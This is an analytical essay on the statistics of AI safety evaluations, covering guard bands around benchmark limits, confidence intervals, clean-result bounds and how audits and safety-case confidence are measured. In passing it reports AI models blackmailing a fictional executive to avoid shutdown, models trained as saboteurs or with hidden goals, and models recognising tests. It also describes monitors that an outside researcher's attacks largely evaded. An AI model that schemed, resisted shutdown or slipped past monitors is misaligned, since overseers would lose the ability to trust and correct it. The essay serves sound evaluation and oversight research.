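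Grok 4.1 scored very close to the 50% limit on MASK. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports dishonesty rates of 49% for the version that reasons before answering and 46% for the version that answers directly. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes the testing as in line with the company's framework. The public set in *The MASK Benchmark* has 1,000 scenarios. If xAI ran each of them once and the scenarios are unrelated, the standard error is 1.6 points. The upper bound is then 51.6% for the reasoning version, which is above the limit, and 48.6% for the other, which is below it. With a flat prior, the probability that the reasoning version's true rate was below 50% is only 74%. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, reports 27% on a modified version of MASK, which is too far below the limit for noise of this size to matter.

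A model would have to score well below the limit of 1 in 20 to show that it meets the limit. If it answered 9 of 200 restricted queries, its score of 4.5% would be under the limit, but the 95% upper bound on its answer rate would be below 5% only if it answered 4 or fewer. For Grok 4.20, xAI gives no figure for these queries and writes only that its input filter refuses "almost all direct requests."

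A guard band doesn't help if the developer waives the limit. When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, it argued that the model's MASK results were not a serious concern because people would use the model for coding. A LessWrong post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objects that the MASK limit had no exception for intended use.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect from 30 June, has no numerical benchmark limits. Its criteria for accepting a risk now include "a margin of security," and the final decision takes into account how robust and reliable the evaluation methods were. This is an improvement in one respect, since the company now mentions uncertainty. But anyone could compare 49% with a limit of 50%, and nobody outside xAI can check a margin of unknown size around an unknown limit.

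### Building the interval

The upper bounds so far use the method that Miller recommended in 2024, from which much current practice derives. By the central limit theorem (CLT), the average of many independent results is approximately normal, so an evaluator can calculate an interval directly from the standard error. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) that this is unsafe with fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated 80,000 small benchmarks with known true abilities and measured each kind of interval's coverage, which is how often it contained the true value. With 100 items, the normal approximation's 95% intervals had 92.5% coverage.

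They recommend two alternatives to the normal approximation, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a flat prior. The Wilson interval contains every ability compatible with the observed score, each tested with the standard error at that ability. The normal approximation uses the standard error at the observed score throughout. They advise against the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval because it is usually wider than necessary. Its upper bound is the ability at which a score this low or lower would occur 5% of the time. The extra width is less of a drawback in a safety case that claims an ability is low, because it errs towards caution.

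| Method | Upper bound, 42 of 100 solved | Upper bound, 1 of 20 solved |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 50.1% | 13.0% |
| Wilson | 50.2% | 19.6% |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 50.3% | 20.7% |
| Exact | 50.7% | 21.6% |

The choice of method hardly matters for the invented benchmark, where the four bounds lie within 0.6 points of each other. Allowing for related tasks and for the setup moved the bound by 5 points. The method matters much more for a small test with a score near zero. If the limit were 15%, a model that solved 1 of 20 tasks would pass by the normal approximation and fail by every other method. The evalstats package, from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), gives no statistics for tests with fewer than 15 items.

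All four methods treat the tasks as unrelated. Miller's clustered standard error corrects for this, but it uses the task families in the test to estimate how much families differ from one another, so the test must include a good number of families.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the coverage of intervals when a benchmark has few families. One experiment used GSM-Symbolic, which turns each school mathematics question into many variants. With 20 templates and 5 variants of each, the same layout as the invented benchmark, intervals that ignored the families had 69% coverage. Resampling whole families, a method called the cluster bootstrap, raised it to 93%. With 10 templates and 10 variants of each, the figures were 51% and 85%. On SWE-bench Verified, the cluster bootstrap's coverage fell to 53% when the 40 tasks came from two code repositories. It fell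 to zero when they all came from one, because a single repository gives no information about how repositories differ.

Qiu proposes estimating the correlation within families from other data, such as a pilot or earlier models' results, and widening the naive interval by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98% on GSM-Symbolic. It worked less well for the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts, where coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with 10. A safety case may need that kind of score because an attacker can try repeatedly.

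Repeated runs can also make a score look safer to cite than it is. Suppose the developer runs the 100 tasks five times, averages 42%, and treats the results as 500 independent ones. The standard error seems to be 2.2 points and the upper bound 45.6%, well below the limit. But there are still only 100 different tasks, and the correct bound is 54.0%. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in real data from 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times. Intervals that pooled the runs in this way were about half as wide as they should have been for claims about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for claims about those 99 problems alone.

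### Hierarchical models and their priors

Hierarchical Bayesian models can handle small samples and related tasks together. HiBayES, the software that Luettgau and colleagues describe, can estimate a success rate for each family of tasks while assuming that the rates come from a common distribution, whose centre and spread it also estimates. The estimate for a family with few results therefore draws on results from the other families, which statisticians call partial pooling. The output is a probability distribution over success rates, so an assessor can find the probability that a rate is below 50%.

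In the clustered simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model of this type had the right coverage at every sample size. The comparison somewhat favoured that model, because they generated the data from the same model they fitted. Real data also gives some support. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that, on an agent benchmark, hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's. NIST applied a related model to results from 22 language models and got narrower intervals than simple averages gave, but had to make more assumptions.

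The prior is one of those assumptions, and near a limit it can change the conclusion. Suppose the invented developer expects the model to resemble its predecessor and uses a prior centred on 35%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The probability that the ability is below 50% then rises from 84% to 98%. A sceptic who expects progress and centres the prior on 55% gets 61%. Luettgau and colleagues answer that a prior at least makes the assumption explicit, so others can criticise it. That is a fair defence, but a safety case should then also show the result under a sceptic's prior.

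A hierarchical model's overall estimate also depends on how it weights each domain. In Luettgau and colleagues' analysis, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. The plain average is 78%, because most of the items test reasoning, while the hierarchical estimate was midway between the two domain scores. If the limit were 70%, the plain average would be above it and the hierarchical estimate below it. Which estimate is relevant depends on the danger the limit is meant to guard against, and that can't be determined from the data.

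### When people set the limit

The invented limit of 50% rests on an assumption about how well apprentices perform. Suppose the developer checks it by asking ten apprentices to attempt the tasks. They solve 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points between individuals, so the baseline has a standard error of 4.7 points. The standard error of the difference between model and baseline is the square root of 7.9² + 4.7², or 9.2 points. The model now has to score at most about 35%, and belief in the claim at a score of 42% drops to 81%. With only three apprentices, the model has to score at most about 31%.

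A task-by-task comparison would remove more of this error the more closely people and models agree on which tasks are hard. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' results on the same questions, but the correlation between people and models may be lower. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty question writers assigned and the difficulty for the models. The developer should therefore measure how much error the comparison removes before relying on that reduction.

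xAI prints human baselines as single figures beside Grok 4.20's scores. On ProtocolQA, a test about fixing failed laboratory experiments, both the model and the people scored 79%. Without an error on either figure, a reader can't tell which is better. On CloningScenarios, a test of genetic cloning problems, xAI's text describes the model as worse than people, although its table has the model at 67% and people at 60%.

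xAI adds that the baselines probably understate what specialists can do. That is a bias, and its direction matters. If the people who set the baseline performed worse than the group they represent, the limit is too low and an inability claim is harder to make than it should be. If the developer recruited unusually good apprentices, the limit is too high, and a model could pass while matching an ordinary one.

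### Choosing among several results

A guard band allows for the error in one result, so it gives less protection than promised if the developer collects several results and cites the one it likes best. With a passing score of 37%, a model whose ability is exactly 50% has a 5% chance of passing. If the developer runs the benchmark five times and cites the lowest score, the chance rises to about 12%. The increase is limited because the runs share their tasks and setup. If the developer instead tests five such checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in training), each on fresh tasks with its own setup, the chance that at least one passes is 23%.

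The simplest protection is to decide beforehand which checkpoint and settings count, and to report every result. The checkpoint should be the one people will use. xAI reports results for the final deployed version unless it notes otherwise, but it gave outside evaluators an early version.

Citing the highest of several scores makes an inability claim more cautious. Suppose the testers make five attempts to draw out the model's full ability, each with a different prompt and harness. On average, the best of the five will overestimate the model's ability in a typical setup by about 5 points, which lowers the chance that a model at the limit passes from 5% to about 0.5%. The highest score is also more relevant to an inability claim, because a determined attacker would look for the best setup too. It doesn't protect against an unusually hard set of tasks, since all five attempts use the same set,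 or against a technique that none of the testers tried. If the safety case depends on the model being good at something, such as detecting attacks, citing the highest score is unsafe because it tends to overstate that ability.

The risk of making at least one wrong claim grows with the number of limits tested. Suppose a developer tests ten abilities, each exactly at its limit, with a 5% chance of wrongly clearing each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong claim is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To reduce this to 5%, the developer could allow only a 0.5% chance of error per limit. On the invented benchmark, the guard band would then be 20 points and the passing score about 30%.

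The developer needs this correction if it will rely on whichever claims succeed. If it will release the model only when all ten succeed, a model that is over any limit still has at most a 5% chance of release. The main problem is then false alarms, because a safe model with a 90% chance of passing each test passes all ten only 35% of the time. The developer will want to repeat the failed test, but accepting a pass on a second attempt with fresh tasks raises the chance of missing a danger from 5% to almost 10%. Averaging the two attempts avoids this increase.

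Luettgau and colleagues argue that a hierarchical model needs no such correction, since it estimates everything together and pulls extreme results towards the rest. That makes sense when most extreme results are flukes. But a safety case has to account for an AI model that is weak in nine areas and dangerously strong in the tenth, and pooling lowers the estimate for the tenth.

### Whether any model could pass

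One objection to wide guard bands is that every useful model will fail. This is partly right in the invented example. A model with a true ability of 42% is below the limit, but with a passing score of 37% it would fail about three times in four. The guard band would penalise a harmless model because the test is imprecise.

The margin shrinks as measurement improves. The 300 extra tasks in 60 new families would cut the standard error to 4.7 points and raise the highest passing score to 42.2%, so the developer could cite its 42%. Re-running the old tasks, even without limit, would raise the highest passing score only to about 38%. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern on their programming problems, where unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and 23% at most. They advise using two or three runs to measure the noise and spending the rest of the budget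 on new problems.

A developer can use a power analysis to work out in advance how many tasks it needs. Miller recommends this for comparing models, and it works as well for comparing a model with a limit. Suppose the developer wants a model with a true ability of 42% to have an 80% chance of passing, and a model at the limit to have a 5% chance. The standard error must then be 3.2 points. With a single setup (one prompt, grader and harness), this takes about 4,000 tasks, because the setup alone contributes 3 points to the standard error. Averaging over five setups reduces the number to about 630 tasks in about 125 families.

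Dropping the margin would also reward bad measurement. Without it, a model with a true ability of 55% passes the 100-task benchmark 26% of the time and the 400-task version about 14% of the time, so a developer that wanted to release the model would choose the smaller test. With the margin, the developer of a safe model benefits from measuring well.

On the original benchmark, any score between 37% and 63% is too close to the limit to show, at the 5% level, which side of it the model is on. A score in that range therefore doesn't show that the model is dangerous. Adding tasks narrows the range, but some models would need too many for this to be practical. For a model with a true ability of 48%, the same power analysis calls for more than 25,000 tasks, even with 20 setups. Its developer would do better to assume that the model has reached the limit and base the safety argument on safeguards.

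## What a test with no failures shows

A safety argument based on safeguards still needs tests, and the best result a developer can hope for is a clean one, meaning that the evaluator observed no harmful or dangerous behaviour. For example, the safeguards might block every dangerous request, or the model might pass up every chance to sabotage its users' work. Developers want clean results more than any other evidence for a safety case because, for the worst harms, any failure sounds unacceptable. If a model explained how to make a nerve agent even twice during testing, its developer could hardly argue that it was safe.

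The usual standard error is useless for a test with no failures. It depends on s × (1 − s), which is zero when the measured failure rate s is zero, so a model with no failures in 10 prompts would get the same zero-width error bar as a model with no failures in a million.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a share p of prompts, and its answers are independent of one another. It gets through one prompt without a failure with probability 1 − p, and through n prompts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper bound on p, the evaluator looks for the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

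(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same formula for small medical trials. If the true rate were higher than p, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms gives a shortcut known as the rule of three: p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p.

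AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model fails on none of them, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 0.58% by the rule of three and 0.57%, or 1 in 174, by the exact formula.

Doctors were discussing the rule by 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and drug companies now use it for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. The same article warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is. This happens when people read the upper bound as an estimate. If a model has no failures in 30 prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate is 9.5%. The test can't rule out a rate that high, but it doesn't show that the model fails that often.

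*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no adverse effects to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for such effects. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients and assumes that the researchers would have noticed every case.

### One prompt or many attempts

The 0.57% is a rate per prompt, and an attacker can send many prompts. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have a 44% chance of producing at least one harmful answer, and 520 attempts would have a 95% chance. A developer needs about 30,000 test prompts with no failures to show, with 95% confidence, that 100 attempts have less than a 1% chance of producing any harmful answer.

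When an agent has to complete several steps, the risk also depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a published test of two Gemini 1.0 models on a dangerous task with four milestones. The evaluators had started each model ten times from a prepared position at each milestone, and each model failed all 40 of its runs. Suppose a developer wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of ever completing the whole task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the 40 failed runs support that claim for up to 185 attempts at individual milestones. If the agent keeps its progress, they support it for only 10, because the agent no longer needs four unlikely successes in a row.

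Both figures assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in real use never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show how a shared cause can make this assumption false. Suppose that in one campaign out of ten, some circumstance lets the agent pass every milestone. A test that starts afresh for each run would measure a 10% success rate at each of two milestones. Multiplying these rates gives a 1% chance of passing both, but the real chance is 10%.

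### How far a clean result should move an assessor

An assessor can use an upper bound to identify failure rates that are hard to reconcile with the result, but not to decide how much more to trust the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, answers that second question for red-team tests, in which evaluators try to provoke harmful output. Kaur uses mathematics that the paper acknowledges is old to work out, before a test is run, what a test with no failures could establish.

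Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under one, the model fails at a worrying rate p. Under the other, it fails at a lower, acceptable rate rp, where r is a fraction. Kaur mostly sets r to 0.5, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under the other. For a clean result on n independent prompts it is

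likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

The assessor multiplies their earlier odds that the model fails at the worrying rate by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 makes the worrying rate very unlikely.

With 520 clean prompts and a worrying rate of 1 in 100, the ratio is 0.07, so an assessor who began 50% sure that the model is at the worrying rate should end up about 7% sure. If the worrying rate is 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77 and the assessor goes from 50% to 44%. At 1 in 10,000, the assessor's estimate barely changes, because a clean result was almost certain under both hypotheses.

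Solving for n gives the number of clean prompts needed to bring the ratio down to a chosen target τ:

n ≈ −ln τ / [p × (1 − r)]

The target τ follows from the rule that set the guard band for threshold claims. If missing a danger is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and the prior odds are even, τ must be 0.01.

Kaur also calculates the probability that a model with the worrying failure rate p would get a clean result by luck, (1 − p)ⁿ, and calls it the false-certification probability. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, it is 0.5% for a model that fails 1 time in 100 and 59% for a model that fails 1 time in 1,000. The table gives the number of prompts that Kaur's standards require when r is 0.5.

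| What the clean result should achieve | Worrying rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the worrying rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The 5% in the second row is the chance that a bad model passes the test. The chance that a model is bad given that it passed can be much higher or lower, depending on how likely the problem seemed beforehand.

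Solving the formula for the harm rate gives the lowest rate at which a test can still be informative. If a developer can run at most N prompts, that rate is −ln τ / [N × (1 − r)]. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the largest feasible test. Even with no failures, a test of that size could not halve the odds for a harm rarer than about 1 in 72,000, or cut them a hundredfold for one rarer than about 1 in 11,000. Kaur argues that for such harms developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

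The ceiling of 100,000 is a guess about budgets, and some developers already exceed it. OpenAI's researchers used about 1.3 million real conversations in one project on predicting misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. A million independent trials would reduce the lowest testable rate by a factor of ten, but a developer would still need ten times as many trials to test for a harm that is ten times rarer.

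### Eight safety suites

Kaur applied these ideas to eight published test suites, first estimating their power, the chance that a test detects a real difference. For each setting, Kaur ran 8,000 simulations of telling apart a model that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 0.5% of the time.

| Suite | Items | Power |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
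| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

Of the eight suites, XSTest had the lowest statistical power and SafetyBench the highest. None reached the customary 80%, which would take 3,679 prompts for each model. When Kaur raised the worse model's failure rate to 8%, half of the suites reached 80% power.

These figures depend only on the number of items in each suite and on failure rates that Kaur assumed. They don't rank the suites by quality, and two suites in the table don't try to provoke harmful answers. XSTest consists of safe prompts and measures needless refusals, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice exam. Kaur acknowledges this and puts all the suites on one scale because developers cite each of them to support releasing a model.

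The simulation also leaves out the benefit of pairing. In the best case, where the safer model fails only on prompts that the other model also fails, a paired comparison on 2,100 prompts has power above 95%.

A test with low power to compare two models can still provide useful evidence if a model passes every item. Seven of the eight suites have at least 299 items. If a model has no failures on one of these suites, and the items really test for the harm, the developer has good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. Developers who dismiss a 520-prompt test because its power is 23% are judging it by its ability to compare two models, which is harder than showing that one model rarely fails.

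### If the alternative is a rate of zero

Safety cases often claim that a model doesn't have the problem at all, which is a stronger claim than that it fails half as often as feared. The rival hypothesis is then a failure rate of zero, under which a clean result is certain, so the likelihood ratio becomes (1 − p)ⁿ. The next table shows the probability that an assessor who began at 50% should assign to the worrying rate after 520 clean prompts.

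| Worrying rate | If the alternative is half that rate | If the alternative is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 43.5% | 37.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49.3% | 48.7% |

Replacing the rival of half the rate with a rival of zero makes a large difference for a common harm but almost none for a rare one, because it only halves the number of prompts needed. With 100,000 prompts, the lowest testable rate moves from 1 in 72,000 to 1 in 144,000. Kaur's pessimism about rare harms therefore doesn't depend on having chosen half the rate as the rival. A closer rival would require more prompts. Halving the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.9% rate takes 687 clean prompts, compared with 138 against a 0.5% rate.

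The choice of rival hypothesis matters much more once a failure turns up. Kaur reports that at a worrying rate of 1 in 100, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure, on a logarithmic scale. Both results favour the safer hypothesis in this comparison, so the ratio does not show that a clean test can outweigh a failure. A model at the worrying rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so even a single failure cuts the odds of that rate about sevenfold, while a clean result cuts them fourteenfold. A developer that claims its model never fails gets somewhat more support from a clean test than one that claims it rarely fails, but a single genuine failure refutes the "never" claim, however many other prompts the model passes.

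The worrying rate is also an assumption. Kaur takes it from published estimates of how often models produce each type of harm, and concedes that nobody has good figures for the most dangerous types. But a developer that already knew the rate would have little need for the test. It makes more sense to treat p as the lowest failure rate that would change the decision, and to derive it from the consequences of failure. If a model gets a million requests of one kind a month, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100 harmful answers a month. That may be tolerable for insults, but it is intolerable for help with a pathogen.

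### Related prompts

These calculations treat each prompt as an independent trial, but benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, so the design effect applies here too. Suppose the 520 prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family. Dividing 520 by the design effect of 3.4 gives the equivalent of 153 independent prompts, which raises the upper bound from 0.57% to 1.9%. Kaur considers that division a rough shortcut and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own failure rate. That model gives an upper bound of about 1.2%.

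When no prompt produces a failure, the developer can't estimate the correlation from its own results, because they fit a correlation of 0 and a correlation of 1 equally well. If the correlation were 1, 520 prompts from 20 templates would amount to only 20 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 14%. Qiu's remedy of using the correlation measured on other models works only if those models failed on the same suite. Otherwise the developer has to state the bound using a pessimistic guess at the correlation.

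### Test prompts and real use

A test with no failures on one kind of input places no upper limit on the failure rate for another kind. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 messages that real users had sent to chatbots. By two measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' messages. This is weaker evidence against the benchmarks than it seems, because the users were mostly making ordinary requests, whereas the benchmarks are meant to imitate attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

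Running more trials doesn't help when they cover a narrow range of situations. *The perilous state of frontier AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how Anthropic responded to models that blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being shut down. The company reduced the blackmail rate to zero in 50,000 simulations, but warned that the fix might not extend beyond the scenarios tested. According to the post, a follow-up in 2026 confirmed this concern in new environments. The rule of three would have put the upper bound on the blackmail rate at about 1 in 17,000, but only for the scenarios tested.

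In November 2026 Anthropic published a paper arguing that tests based on single prompts may not reveal how a model behaves in real use. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* gives the example of a model that answers properly at first but stops doing so as a user gradually changes the context. A suite of 520 opening messages could produce no failures on any run without testing for that problem.

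Models that recognise a test don't always behave better in it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models prone to "metagaming" (roughly, guessing what a test is meant to measure) respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in production. A test like this may be useful for ranking models even when its failure rate is wrong, but a safety case that cites a test with no failures depends on that rate being right.

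One remedy is to test with real conversations. In an OpenAI project described by The Decoder, researchers took past conversations and had an unreleased model write the next reply. When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed substantially between models, this method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for standard tests. When the researchers asked a model whether it was being tested, it recognised the standard tests at least 98.9% of the time. The method can only cover situations that earlier users created, so it provides little evidence about future attackers.

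### Detection rates and positive controls

Some claims in safety cases are not about a rate per prompt. The model either has a hidden goal or it doesn't, and an audit, which may involve thousands of conversations, either finds it or misses it. For these claims, the likelihood ratio of a clean audit is

(1 − d) / (1 − f)

where d is the detection rate, the chance that the audit flags a model with the problem, and f is the false-alarm rate, the chance that it flags a model without it. Kaur uses the same expression for any test in which people adapt their attacks as they go. If d is 90% and f is 10%, one clean audit cuts the odds ninefold. If d is 90% and f is 85%, the audit flags nearly everything, and even five independent clean audits cut the odds less than eightfold. A high success rate against bad models is therefore not enough to make a clean result informative.

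The formula also shows why the number of prompts in an audit can mislead. An expert who sends 100 messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial would need another expert starting from scratch.

The evaluator can't measure d on the model under test without knowing whether that model has the problem. Measuring d therefore requires a positive control, a model known to have the problem. Laboratories create one by training a model to misbehave, then ask auditors who don't know what it was trained to do to investigate it, as Anthropic did in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025).

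Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues ran such an exercise at Anthropic (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and kept two harmless ones for comparison. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a human auditor had two hours to work out from the results which models were saboteurs. The auditor classified all five correctly.

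On its own, the automated agent caught only one of the three. It nearly always recorded the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but the evidence disappeared when it averaged its scores and wrote its overall reports, because all five models misbehaved in other, more erratic ways. A developer that cited only those reports would have reported two saboteurs as clean. The auditor found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

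Catching three out of three is a good result, but the sample is tiny. The reasoning behind the rule of three gives a 95% lower bound on the detection rate of 0.05^(1/3), or 37%. At that rate, and with no false alarms, a clean audit might leave the odds that a model is bad at 63% of what they were. To show with 95% confidence that an audit catches at least 90% of bad models, the auditors would have to catch 29 out of 29.

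The controls also have to resemble the problem the developer fears. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to hide, and they expect models that made only subtle, mistake-like errors to be much harder to catch. If the control is easier to catch than a real misaligned model would be, the measured detection rate is too high and the clean audit is weaker evidence than it appears.

### What a missed control does to the argument

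Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to a real model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, but Anthropic found no sign of a coherent hidden goal. It reasoned that the model either had no unknown dangerous tendencies, had some and concealed them, or had some that the tests failed to bring out. With moderate confidence, it judged the first explanation significantly more likely. Alexa Pan examined the update in a July 2026 critique of how reliably alignment assessments before release would detect misalignment.

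The detection rate determines how much the part of the assessment that found no problems contributes to that conclusion. Anthropic had tested its auditing in four exercises with deliberately misaligned models. The audits succeeded in the first three exercises, but the latest audit missed a model that misbehaved only in circumstances the audit did not recreate.

Counting each exercise as one trial gives a detection rate of 75%, with a 95% lower bound of 25%. If an assessor had put the chance of a hidden goal at 10% before the audit, a clean audit would lower it to 2.7% at the 75% detection rate and to 7.7% at the 25% rate, ignoring false alarms. In the worse case, the audit adds little to the argument, and most of the confidence must come from other evidence.

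Even this calculation is optimistic, because it treats the exercises as samples of one thing, when the average detection rate depends on which kinds of misaligned model the company decided to build. An audit may catch nearly every model that misbehaves openly but almost none that misbehave only in rare conditions, so a safety case needs a separate detection rate for each kind. Anthropic accepts much of this, writing that audits are better evidence against a consistent hidden goal than against bad behaviour with a narrow trigger, for which it relies more on monitoring the model in real internal use. It also points out that its monitoring caught the behaviour the audit missed, and that this behaviour would not have arisen in the way its staff were using models at the time.

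Detection rates for monitoring vary just as much. Anthropic's monitor flagged all the artificial records of dangerous or scheming behaviour it was tested on. But a researcher from METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks attacking the system, and the monitor caught almost none of the attacks that used the researcher's best strategy. Anthropic thinks the model is unlikely to discover such strategies without help. That may be right, but the safety case has to support this claim about the model's abilities separately.

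### Making a rare harm testable

For harms that occur about once in 100 prompts, a few hundred independent, realistic prompts are enough for strong evidence, and 915 would satisfy even an assessor who considers a missed danger 100 times as bad as a delay. Such a test is cheap to run, and the developer can state in advance how strong the evidence will be if no failures occur.

A developer can sometimes change the test so that a rarer harm can be detected in a feasible number of trials. Counting borderline answers as failures raises the failure rate, though the test then measures a broader kind of harm. Better attacks also raise the failure rate. Suppose a positive control misbehaves on 1 in 10,000 ordinary prompts but on 1 in 10 prompts that experts have designed to provoke it. Keeping the chance of false certification below 5% takes 29,956 trials with the ordinary prompts but only 29 with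 the designed ones, provided that the model under test would respond to the designed prompts as the control did.

Building enough controls takes the most work, at least when each one has to be trained. Instructing an ordinary model to act out a problem takes less. Anthropic did this with an older Claude model, and its automated auditor caught 7 out of 10 planted quirks, so the 95% lower bound on the detection rate is 39%. A model following instructions is a poorer stand-in for a misaligned model than one trained to misbehave, so these controls are best for finding out early that an audit doesn't work.

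## How uncertainty in several results combines in the top claim

A safety case usually cites many results, but the decision to deploy depends on its top claim. In the invented example, a flat prior and the full standard error turned a score of 42% into an 84% belief that the model's hacking ability is below its limit. If the developer also tests for other dangers, or uses more hacking benchmarks, an assessor has to combine several such beliefs. Three beliefs of 84% can produce a confidence in the top claim of 53% or of more than 99%, depending on how the claims are related.

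### When every claim must hold

Suppose the developer claims that the model lacks three dangerous abilities: hacking, designing pathogens and evading monitoring. Each ability has its own benchmark and limit, and for each one the assessor is 84% sure that the model is below the limit. The top claim is true only if the model is below all three limits.

If the claims are independent, learning that one is false would not change the assessor's belief in the others. The confidences (c) then multiply:

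confidence in the top claim = c₁ × c₂ × c₃

The result is 60%. (The belief is 84.4% before rounding, and the calculations below use that value.)

The sum of doubts doesn't require independence. Doubt (d) is 1 minus confidence. The top claim fails if at least one lower claim fails, and the probability of that can't exceed the three doubts added together:

doubt in the top claim ≤ d₁ + d₂ + d₃

The doubts in the three claims, 15.6% each, add up to 47%, so confidence in the top claim is at least 53%. It is 53% if no two of the claims can be false together, and 84% if all three must be true or false together. It can't be higher than 84%, because a claim that requires three things can't be more probable than any one of them. An assessor who knows nothing about how the claims depend on one another can say only that confidence is between 53% and 84%, limits known as the Fréchet bounds.

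Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for overall risk that shows how this range affects a decision. It multiplies the risk if the argument is right by the confidence in the argument, multiplies the risk if the argument is wrong by the doubt (one minus the confidence), and adds the two. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious incident is 0.1% if the argument is right and 5% if it is wrong. The overall chance is then 0.9% at 84% confidence and 2.4% at 53% confidence. In both cases, almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

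The range narrows as confidence in the lower claims rises. With 98.3% confidence in each of the three, confidence in the top claim is between 95% and 98.3%, however the three depend on each other. Reaching 98.3% on the invented benchmark means lowering the highest acceptable score from 37% to about 33%.

### Seven components and 95% confidence

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied both rules to the fragment of Goemans and colleagues' cyber template that covers the plan for novel attacks. The fragment's claim is that the developer would detect such an attack and take the AI system offline within seven days. Monitoring has one day to detect the attack, and staff then have five days to update the safety case and one more to take the system offline.

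Barrett and colleagues made up probabilities to illustrate the calculation. Each of the three claims has one probability for how well the evidence supports it and another for a side-claim about that evidence. Multiplying each pair gives 48% for detection, 81% for the update and 56% for removal. A further side-claim, at 80%, covers the step that joins the three claims. The product of all seven probabilities is 17%. The seven doubts add up to 150%, which is more than 100%, so the sum-of-doubts method gives a confidence of zero.

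Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence in the top claim. If all seven components are equally strong, each needs a confidence of 99.29% under the sum of doubts and 99.27% under the product rule. They think this would be extremely hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future, such as whether monitoring will detect a kind of attack that nobody has seen. A full safety case has many more components, and with 50, each would need about 99.9%.

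Only the product rule assumes independence, though they describe both rules as doing so. The sum of doubts gives a lower bound on confidence under any dependence, which is why its figures are so low.

Even when the absolute figures are doubtful, the calculation can help a developer decide what to work on. In the fragment, settling a doubt about detection raises one component from 0.6 to 0.85 and the overall result from 17% to 25%, while settling a doubt about removal raises another from 0.8 to 0.9 and the overall result to only 20%.

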